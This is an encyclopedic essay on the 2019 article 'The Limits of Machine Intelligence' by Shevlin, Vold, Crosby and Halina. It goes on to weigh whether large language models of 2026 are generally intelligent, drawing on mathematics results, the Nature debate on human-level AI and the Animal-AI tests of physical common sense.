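# "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" (2019) and the Progress of AI Since

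## What the 2019 paper argued

*The Limits of Machine Intelligence* is a short article about how far artificial intelligence (AI) had come by September 2019 and how to judge its progress. Henry Shevlin, Karina Vold, Matthew Crosby and Marta Halina published it in EMBO Reports, a molecular biology journal that also carries essays on science and society. They concluded that the best systems of the day, though ingenious, fell far short of the general intelligence found in humans and many animals. They thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI "capable of solving almost all tasks that humans can solve", was out of reach for the time being.

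In 2019, Shevlin, Vold and Halina were philosophers at the University of Cambridge, and Crosby was an AI researcher at Imperial College London. Their article, written for biologists, has no equations and mentions bees, crows and octopuses as well as computers.

### The AI of September 2019

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Twenty years later a version of AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Ke Jie. Bishop notes in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* that in 2019 neural networks also reached grandmaster level at StarCraft, a strategy video game in which players see only part of the map. More than 30 countries had announced AI research programmes within three years, and the European Commission had promised to triple its 2017 investment, to €1.5 billion, by 2020. *The Limits of Machine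 Intelligence* does not discuss large language models, the neural networks trained on vast amounts of text that dominate AI in 2026. It mentions language only in connection with voice assistants, machine translation and a few tests.

"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" uses a scheme from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, that sorts AI into three waves. First-wave systems, such as Deep Blue, follow rules that people wrote by hand. Second-wave systems, such as AlphaGo, learn from large data sets, each within a single domain. The third wave, in which DARPA had recently invested more than $2 billion, is meant to produce machines that "function more as colleagues than as tools".

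AlphaGo's training illustrates the difference. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe their solution in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's next move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards moves that won, after which it beat the original in more than 80% of games. They trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position, using another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. In a match, the network trained on human games proposes moves worth exploring, and the second network and fast simulated games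 are used to score the resulting positions.

Deep Blue evaluated positions with a formula that its designers wrote for chess. AlphaGo's networks learned to evaluate Go positions through what Silver and colleagues call general-purpose methods, but the trained program played only Go.

### Three yardsticks for intelligence

Shevlin and colleagues describe narrow AI as systems that excel at specific tasks but cannot apply their resources outside fairly narrow domains. They describe general intelligence as the ability to use "the same core suite of cognitive resources" on a wide range of tasks. They argue that humans have this ability and that other species have a good deal of it too, citing social learning in bees, long-distance navigation in migratory birds, and memory and tool use in the crow family.

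For support they turn to a definition from computer science. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, equate intelligence with "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two had used nearly the same sentence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), where they glossed it as a very general and flexible capacity to succeed. They also gave it a mathematical form:

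Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ ranges over all computable environments that give rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. Agents score higher or lower, with no threshold at which one becomes "general". Nobody can run the test exactly as written, because no procedure computes K in every case. Shevlin and colleagues use the sentence without the formula.

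"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" adds a third measure in its definition of AGI, the share of human tasks that a system can solve. It treats the three measures as roughly equivalent, and says that a machine with the capacity Legg and Hutter describe would be an example of AGI. But something can do well on one measure and poorly on another. A crow is fairly flexible and fairly good at achieving its goals in varied surroundings, yet it can do very few of the things people do. A company could put thousands of specialised programs behind one menu and cover a large part of human work without the programs sharing a common set of abilities. A machine as versatile as a crow would therefore refute the claim that AI trails the animals, but it would not be AGI as the article defines it.

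### The argument step by step

The article does not lay its reasoning out formally. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. General intelligence is flexibility, the use of the same abilities on many different tasks. Peak performance on one task is no sign of it.
2. AlphaGo learned Go from millions of games and cannot apply what it learned to anything else.
3. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks by which researchers compare systems, measure performance on narrow tasks. High scores on them do not indicate general intelligence.
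4. Current systems trail animals on transfer (using in one domain what they learned in another), on retaining what they have learned, and on correcting their own errors.
5. Therefore AGI is not close.

Equating general intelligence with flexibility is largely a matter of definition, and "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" defends it by appeal to usage. When people call a human more intelligent than AlphaGo, they mean that the human can apply the same mind to a vastly broader set of tasks, not that the human calculates faster. About five weeks after the article appeared, two of its authors submitted a paper that gave more credit to peak performance, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Crosby and Shevlin, 2020). It replied to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Crosby and Shevlin objected that this definition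 leaves out the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer of dazzling symphonies who cannot reliably feed or clothe himself. They suggested that a definition of intelligence should give some weight to how hard a task the system can solve. AlphaGo fits the description of a fragile genius fairly well, although Crosby and Shevlin do not draw the parallel. Their view is compatible with the 2019 article, which allows that AlphaGo counts as intelligent by many definitions, but it does mean that "narrow" should not be read as "unintelligent".

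"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" describes AlphaGo as learning by self-play, but the 2016 program started from human games. Only a later version, AlphaGo Zero, began from random play with no human data. The error doesn't undermine the argument, which depends on the claim that the skill doesn't transfer beyond Go. On this point the article cites *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), which reviewed the state of transfer at the time. Transfer did already exist in a weak form. In one experiment, a network learned 13 Atari video games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play per game. It then learned new games faster than an untrained network did, reaching scores after one or two million frames that would otherwise have taken four or five million. Lake and colleagues observed informally that people reach that level in a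 few minutes.

One objection is that the comparison is unfair, because a person learning a new video game brings years of other experience. Lake and colleagues accept that people start from a much richer base of knowledge, and they propose building such a base into machines. A second objection is that one trained program's inability to do anything but play Go is weak evidence of how general the underlying approach might become. DeepMind followed AlphaGo with a series of programs leading to MuZero, which applied one learning method to several board games and to Atari games. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) cites the series as progress in generality as well as in capability, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

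Shevlin and colleagues name ImageNet (labelling photographs), MNIST (reading handwritten digits) and StarCraft as tests of narrow skill. They argue that even tests once aimed at general intelligence lost credibility, because the systems that did well on them typically used techniques that could not be generalised to other problems. These tests include the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and the Winograd schema, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone does not settle it. Chess and Go had also lost credibility as tests of general intelligence, because the programs that won showed that the games "do not require general intelligence after all".

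This argument risks being circular, because if a test stops measuring intelligence whenever a machine passes it, no machine can ever succeed. Legg and Hutter noticed the pattern in 2007, when they remarked that chess largely reduces to brute-force search and that the concept of intelligence would keep changing with technology. The EMBO article avoids this problem by discounting a test on the grounds that the winning technique works nowhere else, not merely because a machine passed it. A system that passed many such tests with the same resources would escape the objection.

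The comparison with animals has the least evidence behind it. "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" explains why such comparisons are difficult. A mirror test suits only species with decent eyesight, and a fish cannot do a tool-use task designed for an elephant's trunk. An animal may also fail a test because it cannot control an impulse, rather than because it lacks the ability being tested. Machines share neither bodies nor evolutionary history with any of these animals. The article suggests several ways forward, including a competition that sets artificial agents tasks from animal research (the Animal-AI Olympics) and "intelligence profiles" based on the kinds of learning a system can do. Associative learning is widespread among animals, fewer species learn by watching their own kind, and causal reasoning about how to complete a task may be limited to humans and birds.

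Researchers can measure transfer, retention and error correction even in a system with no body. But "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" reports no measurements to support its claim that the AI of the time did not "come close to biological entities on any of these metrics", and it has just said that the field is still looking for adequate tests. The claim was plausible in 2019, when the gap was wide enough to see without measurement, but it is a judgement and gives later readers no baseline for measuring progress.

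A large gap between machines and animals does not by itself show how long it will take to close, so the conclusion needs another assumption. "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" argues that research had made headway on separate problems, such as forgetting and learning from few examples, but that AGI would be approaching only when many such advances came together in a single system. It gives no estimate of how quickly that might happen.

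### What the authors left open

"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" contains no prediction that AGI is imminent. It says that daily headlines might make it seem as if machines were about to match humans, but it attributes this impression to no one in particular. The only forecast it quotes is from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that neither deep learning nor any approach yet proposed for the third wave of AI would lead to genuine intelligence. Shevlin and colleagues do not endorse his view. They add that perhaps AI is on the right track, and that they see no reason why AGI should be impossible in principle, since nature is full of complex systems with general intelligence.

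"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" also does not say that AGI needs new ideas. David Hume thought that all operations of the mind were associations of ideas, and the psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that associative learning underlay all animal behaviour. The paper argues that if something like this is true, steady improvement of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that AlphaGo used, might achieve most of what AGI requires. Bigger networks with more computing power might even be "all we need". The paper considers it too early to tell.

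"The Limits of Machine Intelligence" gives no date for AGI. The closest it comes is a remark that autonomous AGI "might not be achievable in the near future". Crosby and Shevlin were a little blunter in October 2019, when they called lifelong, cumulative and open-ended learning "a long way away". The article does predict that the next decade would be crucial for settling whether AGI requires major conceptual leaps. That decade runs to 2029, so any verdict reached in 2026 is interim.

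The article does not use the term "common sense" in its argument, though a reader may see it described as a claim that machines lack common sense. Several of the abilities it lists would usually be called common sense, including object permanence (knowing that a hidden thing still exists) and causal reasoning. The phrase itself appears in a 2020 paper on the Animal-AI competition. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute that supported the EMBO article, reproduces that paper's abstract on its page about Crosby.

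### People aided by AI

Near its end, "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" also raises the possibility that humans may be part of the first "artificial" general intelligences. Voice assistants and route planners already helped people make decisions in 2019. Later systems might draw a user's attention to things she would otherwise miss, or help her anticipate what her friends will feel and do.

The idea draws on *AI Extenders* (2019), in which Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as an external element so closely coupled to a person's thinking that removing it takes away all of its benefit, or more if the person's own skill has declined in the meantime. In their example, someone who gives a novel to a translation program and collects the result has outsourced the job, while someone who works with the program, learning where it fails and correcting it, is using it as an extender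 and may translate better than either could alone. Extenders raise their own problems, such as whether students should take exams with them and who is responsible for a mistake by a doctor who relies on one.

In such a pairing the human supplies the generality, so the proposal leaves open whether a machine could have it alone. Shevlin and colleagues expect hybrids of humans and AI, along with new ideas from neuroscience, to become critical if existing methods fail to match animals.

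## Whether language models count as generally intelligent

Shevlin and colleagues concluded that chess and Go "do not require general intelligence after all" because machines without it had won at both. AlphaGo, for example, beat a Go champion, but it lacks general intelligence because it can only play Go.

The reasoning is valid, and the middle step, that AlphaGo is narrow, is easy to defend without taking a view about Go. AlphaGo cannot take in a chess position, let alone a sentence. Deep Blue can likewise be shown to be narrow with evidence from outside chess.

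A large language model (LLM) is a harder case, because a single trained network does mathematics, writes programs, translates and holds a conversation. Anyone who wants to repeat the argument about Go must first show that the model lacks general intelligence, which they cannot do by pointing to its success at mathematics. Separate specialised programs can play chess and translate, so neither task on its own requires general intelligence, but a single system might still need it to do both and thousands of other things. Special-purpose machines may be able to do most of the individual tasks in a person's day, but nobody concludes from this that the person's intelligence is narrow.

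A 2024 paper, *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations*, calls this the "scope challenge". People can easily dismiss a calculator's arithmetic or a slime mould's spatial problem-solving as having little to do with human intelligence. They have more trouble dismissing a system that translates between several hundred languages within seconds and answers graduate-level questions in hundreds of disciplines, because these abilities extend things that people do and call intelligent.

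A sceptic can still rescue the argument by reclassifying each task as narrow once a machine masters it, but this makes the claim that machines lack general intelligence unfalsifiable. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a trend in this direction, in which each advance in AI leads people to restrict "real" intelligence further, towards "those things that only humans can do". The 2019 article discounts a test when the winning technique works nowhere else, and one can check whether this is true of each new system.

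### The Turing test and Winograd schemas

In 2019 that check counted against the systems that did well on the Turing test, machine translation and Winograd schemas, but it no longer does. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for a human 73% of the time. That was much more often than they took actual people for human, according to Johnson, writing for the university. OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, and it could also write code and translate.

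Winograd schemas support the same conclusion. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Anyone translating the sentence into French has to do the same, because the pronoun must match the gender of its noun, and the French word for trophy is masculine while the word for suitcase is feminine. A model that translates such sentences correctly is applying the ability that the schemas test to a different task.

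Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give better reasons to distrust these tests in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Chatbots such as Eugene Goostman, which posed as a teenage boy, reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmarks directly, or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. Both objections would apply whichever system passed, so raising them isn't moving the goalposts. But they make GPT-4.5's 73% weak evidence of general intelligence, so the case for LLMs has to rest on harder tasks.

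### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that by 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems "across most areas of mathematics".

On 6 October OpenAI released far more in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, along with versions of proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release held 722 papers in 372 groups, or roughly one group for every eleven problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent,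 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's staff therefore did not steer the model through most of the proofs.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. A day later a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had confirmed every step. Williams' headline credits the mathematician, while the Euronews headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), credits AI. The result is an example of the partnership between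 people and machines predicted in the 2019 article.

These results are weaker evidence of generality than their fame suggests. Mathematics is a single subject, though a varied one, and a model that could do nothing else would be as specialized as AlphaGo, only on a larger scale. Claude differs from AlphaGo in that people also use it to write software, draft letters and talk. The evidence also comes from several systems: GPT-4.5 in the Turing test, an unreleased OpenAI model in October, and Claude in November. An argument for generality needs one system that does all these things, because adding up the best results of different models overstates what any of them can do.

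### AlphaGo, a honeybee and a language model

The 2019 article measured intelligence by flexibility, by success in varied environments and by the share of human tasks a system can do. The three measures rank AlphaGo, a honeybee and an LLM differently.

| Measure | AlphaGo | Honeybee | LLM in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same abilities on many different tasks | No, only on Go | Somewhat: it forages, navigates and learns from other bees | Yes, for tasks in text and code; how much the tasks share inside the network is in dispute |
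| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | One environment | Many outdoors, almost none elsewhere | Many that it can reach through text and software, few physical ones |
| Can do a large share of human tasks | One | Almost none | Much work at a desk, little with the hands |

Bees can learn flexibly, within limits. A bee can learn that either of two scents alone means sugar while the mixture does not, which it could not do by adding up what it had learned about each scent. However, bees inherit much of their skill at building and communicating, so a wide repertoire does not by itself prove general ability. The same doubt applies to LLMs, because their training text already contains examples of most of what users ask for.

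The bee is more flexible than AlphaGo and can act in a wider range of environments, as one would expect from the 2019 article, but it does very slightly worse on human tasks. The LLM does far better than both on human tasks. Whether it can act in a wider range of environments than the bee depends on which environments are counted, since the model has no way to act in a meadow and the bee has no way to act in an office. Legg and Hutter's formula would settle the matter, but no one can compute it.

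Whether AI still falls far short of animals in 2026 depends on the measure. "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" also considers physical settings, and gives reliable self-driving vehicles and household robots that cope with a varied home as examples of what animal-like flexibility would make possible.

### The argument in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then require ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance within those domains (depth). They judge how much of each is enough by comparison with humans, who clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which clearly do not.

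Much of the argument removes requirements that no individual person could meet. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, outdo humans or work the way a brain does. The evidence falls into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Johnson reports that the best models had already met the first two. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would belong in the third tier if any mathematical result does, though a human mathematician shared in the work.

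Critics soon attacked the definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the argument moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. Daniel Story made a related point in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He wrote that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. They defend disembodied intelligence by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his mind. Story replied that such an alien may well be intelligent and still lack some of the abilities in the definition, such as motor control.

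The 2019 definition of AGI makes the difficulty worse, because it covers almost all "tasks that humans can solve" and doesn't limit them to cognitive ones. An LLM that cannot cook or lay bricks falls short of that definition, but it may still be generally intelligent in the article's other sense, flexibility. The dispute would be much smaller if both sides said which sense they meant.

A second group of objections concerns agency. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not set their own goals or act unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone consulted it. Will Conner, another commenter on the Daily Nous post, thought they dismissed the objection too quickly. He wrote that it is at least plausible that general intelligence requires a system to carry knowledge across domains and to form new goals when circumstances change. The 2019 article is closer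 to Chen's view, since it treats greater autonomy as something that more general systems "might also exhibit", not as part of the definition. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the rewards come from the environment, so an agent can score well without choosing its own goals.

Chen and his co-authors also respond to the objection that LLMs hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. They note that people have false memories and cognitive biases and are still intelligent. That is true, but Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a difference that this reply omits. In one experiment, people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions and often reached the same classifications. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was flagged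 in the input. The 2019 article includes error correction among its measures of intelligence, and a system that doesn't detect its own uncertainty will be poor at correcting its errors.

### Behaviour and what lies behind it

The deepest disagreement is over whether behaviour is enough to show that a language model is generally intelligent. Chen and his co-authors argue that people infer one another's understanding from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and that it is only fair to judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that a look-up table pairing every possible input with a good reply could pass any test conducted by keyboard without being at all intelligent. In his view, when a person answers well, our evidence includes knowing that a human brain produced the answer. He compared the situation to shopping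 for fruit, where a glance is enough to identify it until shoppers learn that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

Maudlin is right that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. But the 2019 definition excludes his table, because it stores a separate answer for each question and so has no common set of abilities to apply. For an LLM, the question is whether its many skills draw on shared abilities or are separate skills within one network. Tests on unfamiliar tasks are one way to investigate this empirically.

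Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a similar argument using a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also do this with pictures they had never seen, but the three argue that this does not imply flexible reasoning beyond the training. This argument is in tension with their use of Legg and Hutter's definition, which they cite as the original standard that LLMs fail to meet. That definition scores an agent only on how much reward it earns, regardless of how it earns it.

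They also wrote before the autumn, at a time when they could dismiss AI proofs of isolated problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list because the proofs mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. The objection about obscurity does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) rejects the premise that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that testing LLMs on their language is circular because engineers optimise them to produce language that looks thoughtful, so the same tests are used to build the system and to evaluate it. He would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knew the law.

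But Salvaggio makes an exception for computer code. Code either runs or it doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same is true of a proof checked in Lean. His objection still applies when words are meant to convey something the writer has experienced or means, as in a study of police brutality or in consoling a lonely person. He argues that in these cases fluent text is much weaker evidence that the machine can do what it appears to do.

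Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar distinction for different reasons. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers.

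If the gap is as wide as they think, LLMs are narrow in a new way. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas an LLM would do well on questions with checkable answers and worse on questions that call for judgement, whatever the subject. This is a better objection than reclassifying solved tasks, because it specifies in advance something a more general system should be able to do. Chen and his co-authors compare LLMs with individual people, most of whom could not write an acceptable research paper either, so the objection doesn't refute them. But it is a reason not to treat LLMs' results in mathematics as representative of what they can do elsewhere.

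### Generality as a matter of degree

Chen and his co-authors accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* goes further and drops the yes-or-no question. It also separates generality from capability. A fully general system solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and little beyond. A system that solves just as many problems is less general if it misses easy ones and scatters its successes among the very hard ones.

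On this view, an LLM that helps prove a famous theorem but gets a simple question wrong is highly capable but only moderately general. It resembles Crosby and Shevlin's "Fragile Genius", although they were not writing about LLMs. The weak point of this view is its scale of difficulty. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, so claiming that a machine fails at easy problems requires first deciding what "easy" means.

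Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares the first LLMs to ENIAC to argue that they had already crossed the threshold of general intelligence. ENIAC, built in 1945, was a general-purpose computer because it could run looping and conditional instructions, unlike earlier machines. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. The comparison assumes that intelligence has a threshold as clear as the one for computers. Kenny Easwaran, also commenting at Daily Nous, observed that Alan Turing had a precise notion of a universal computing machine, one that can do whatever any other can, but doubted that Turing would have extended it to intelligence.

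Treating generality as a matter of degree fits the evidence better than treating it as a threshold. LLMs are far more general than AlphaGo but still uneven, and one can say so without deciding whether they have reached a threshold that nobody can locate. The 2019 conclusion that machines fall "far short" of animals is also a claim about degree.

### Reception, and the authors since 2019

No one seems to have published a point-by-point rebuttal of the 2019 article. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus do not cite it, although they also rely on Legg and Hutter's definition and contrast success on tests with flexibility. The arguments about whether LLMs are generally intelligent are therefore relevant to the article's claims, but they are not replies to it.

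In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) called for careful and consistent wording in comparisons of artificial and biological intelligence. Six months later came the EMBO article "The Limits of Machine Intelligence," which they co-wrote. Salvaggio raises a closely related worry about words such as "knowing." But the EMBO article accepts, as a useful umbrella definition, the 1950s proposal that AI is a machine behaving in ways people would call intelligent in a human. Its only objection is that the definition doesn't separate narrow from general intelligence.

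In 2026 Shevlin published *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality* and took a job at Google DeepMind. The paper is about whether AI systems have mental states, which is a separate question from how general their abilities are. His new job is not evidence of what he now thinks of the 2019 argument.

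## Physical common sense and transfer to unfamiliar tasks

Animals are a natural standard for a claim about flexibility, because an animal such as a crow copes with changing surroundings without language or schooling. Tests are also available, since comparative psychologists, who study how different species think and learn, have spent a century refining experiments on memory, tool use and self-control. AI researchers have often relied instead on existing games such as chess, which were not designed to test a particular ability, as Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) note in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*.

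As the 2019 article warned, an animal may fail a test because of its senses, limbs or self-control. In the cylinder test, food lies inside a transparent tube with openings at the ends, and the animal faces the tube from the side. To reach the food, it must first move away from it. An animal that keeps bumping into the tube may not understand the tube, or may understand it but be unable to hold back. An animal may also pass a test without understanding it, by smelling the food in a maze or repeating moves that happened to work in training. Experimenters therefore remove the smell, vary the layout and often count only the first attempt.

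Shevlin and colleagues thought the comparison could still work, because many species share eyesight, the ability to move and an appetite for food. Crosby and Halina, two of the colleagues, helped build a test for machines on that basis.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

The Animal-AI Olympics was a 2019 competition in which programs controlled a simulated animal. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) describe the set-up in *The Animal-AI Environment*. The animal is a ball that can move forwards and backwards and turn left or right, but cannot jump or hold anything. It sees through one camera and senses its own speed. Its fenced arena has simulated gravity, collisions and friction. Green and yellow balls are food, and red ones end the trial with a loss. Experimenters can add walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable boxes. They can also turn off the lights, which turns the camera image black.

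Entrants trained their programs in this "playground" and could arrange the objects however they liked, but they never saw the tests. To pass, an agent had to transfer what it had learned about walls or ramps to a new arrangement. The ten categories of test covered finding food, choosing the better food, getting round obstacles, avoiding harm, spatial reasoning, coping with changed colours, moving in the dark, object permanence, comparing amounts and causal reasoning. Each category had 30 tasks in three slightly different versions, for 900 tests in all. According to Beyret and colleagues, nematode worms can solve some of the easiest, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest.

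A small experiment by the same researchers shows why they kept training and testing separate. They trained one agent on mazes with a 2×2 layout and another in arenas with randomly placed walls but no mazes. The first agent solved 99% of 2×2 mazes but only 78% of 3×3 mazes and 41% of circular ones. The second solved 64%, 70% and 39%. The first agent's near-perfect score on familiar mazes did not reliably predict its skill at mazes in general. Varied practice made the second agent's scores more consistent, but they were lower than the first agent's on every type of maze.

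### Finding food behind a wall

In a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe a test of object permanence. The agent sees food in the middle of a red zone that it must not touch. The lights go out, and the food rolls behind a wall on the left. The agent has to look behind the wall for food it can no longer see.

An agent that heads for visible food fails this task because no food is in view. One that returns to where it last saw the food also fails, because it enters the red zone, which ends the trial. But an agent that always turns left would pass without understanding anything, so one success is weak evidence of understanding. The three versions of each task help because they vary details such as the starting point or the position of objects.

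A different control is needed to rule out a habit of searching behind any wall. In experiments with chicks a few days old, an object the chick has become attached to moves out of sight in an arena with two screens, one of them too small to hide it. A chick that searches only behind the larger screen seems to know something about where the object could be, but it might just prefer large screens. Ruling that out would take another variant of the experiment.

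### Results from 2019 to 2024

Sixty teams worked on the competition for four months. When they submitted a program, they learned only how many tests it had passed. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, trained his agent for 70 million steps on 84×84-pixel images. He also gave it a small reward for gaining height, which taught it to look for ramps, so its skill with them came partly from his hint.

Crosby and colleagues compared the entries with a simple hand-coded program that moved towards food-coloured pixels and away from red ones. They later sorted the tasks into twelve groups, and the table gives the percentage of tests passed in six of them. The averages cover only entries that beat the simple program overall.

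| Type of test | Simple program | Best entry | Average entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an arm of a Y-shaped maze | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Taking a detour to food | 0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Working out where food must be by elimination | 0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Food affected by gravity or resting on objects | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Food that moves out of sight | 0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Using objects as tools | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |

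The agents could find their way to food but did poorly on almost every task that required keeping track of the world. According to the Animal-AI Olympics website, three entries passed all nine tests in a T-shaped maze, while the ten best teams averaged 2% on tool use.

On the gravity tests, the average entry did worse than the simple program. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents, which had trained mostly with food on the ground, did not recognise food in the top half of their view. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether they understood gravity, but they do show a failure of transfer, because the agents had not learned to recognise food wherever it appeared.

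Beyret and colleagues had estimated human performance at close to 100%. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) tested that assumption with 52 children aged six to ten, who attempted 40 of the tasks. The children watched a two-minute video, practised for as long as they wished and steered with arrow keys. They had twice as long per task as the programs, to allow for slower reactions. The children earned an average of 61% of the available points, and 30 competition agents averaged 34%. At least six children solved each task, but the average child scored below the average pass mark, so the tests were harder for people than their designers had assumed.

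Children and agents did about equally well at finding food and choosing between foods. The children did better in the other eight categories, although both groups were poor at using tools. Changing the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling made the agents perform worse, even when they only had to reach food in plain view. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents relied on shortcuts. The children did have the advantage of years of experience with real objects and, in many cases, with video games.

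Voudouris and colleagues later tested DreamerV3, a learning program that builds an internal model of its surroundings and had done very well in Minecraft. It saw images of 64×64 pixels and trained for 25 million steps. Unlike the competition entrants, it practised on one version of every test task. Despite this practice, it would have placed only 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, and it did no better than chance on object permanence. The researchers expected more training or a better order of training tasks to raise its score, so the result doesn't establish a limit on what this kind of program can learn.

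*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena on the same 40 tasks as the children. The models had no special training for the arena. They read a description of the game and wrote short scripts with three commands, to move, turn or write out their reasoning. After each script they received one new image, and they could write at most 30 scripts per task.

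The models passed some of the tests in the first two categories and few of the others. They never outperformed the ten best competition entries, and the children did better throughout. Adding a worked example with pictures made no notable difference. Earlier tests that used only questions had also shown weaknesses. Mecattaf and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4V was the only model to beat chance at judging whether a pictured tower of blocks was stable.

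The interface probably lowered the models' scores considerably. A model that turned 180 degrees in one go received no image until it had finished, so it could turn past food on its right without seeing it. Models often lined up almost correctly, narrowly missed the food and had to turn back. The children and the competition agents could correct their course continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have hidden whatever understanding the models had. All three models are also more than two years old, so their scores don't show how well the models of December 2026 would do.

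Using robots makes it even harder to tell which part of a system is responsible for an ability. Researchers have used language models to write high-level plans that robots then carry out. If such a robot clears a table, its success may come from the language model's understanding of the objects, or mostly from the software that moves the arm. Testing on robots is also slow and expensive, so Mecattaf and colleagues chose a simulation.

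### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. "The Limits of Machine Intelligence" emphasised flexibility, and Chollet's definition also takes into account how much experience a system needs to learn. Under his definition, a program that needs millions of games to master Go gets little credit for doing so, however strong it becomes.

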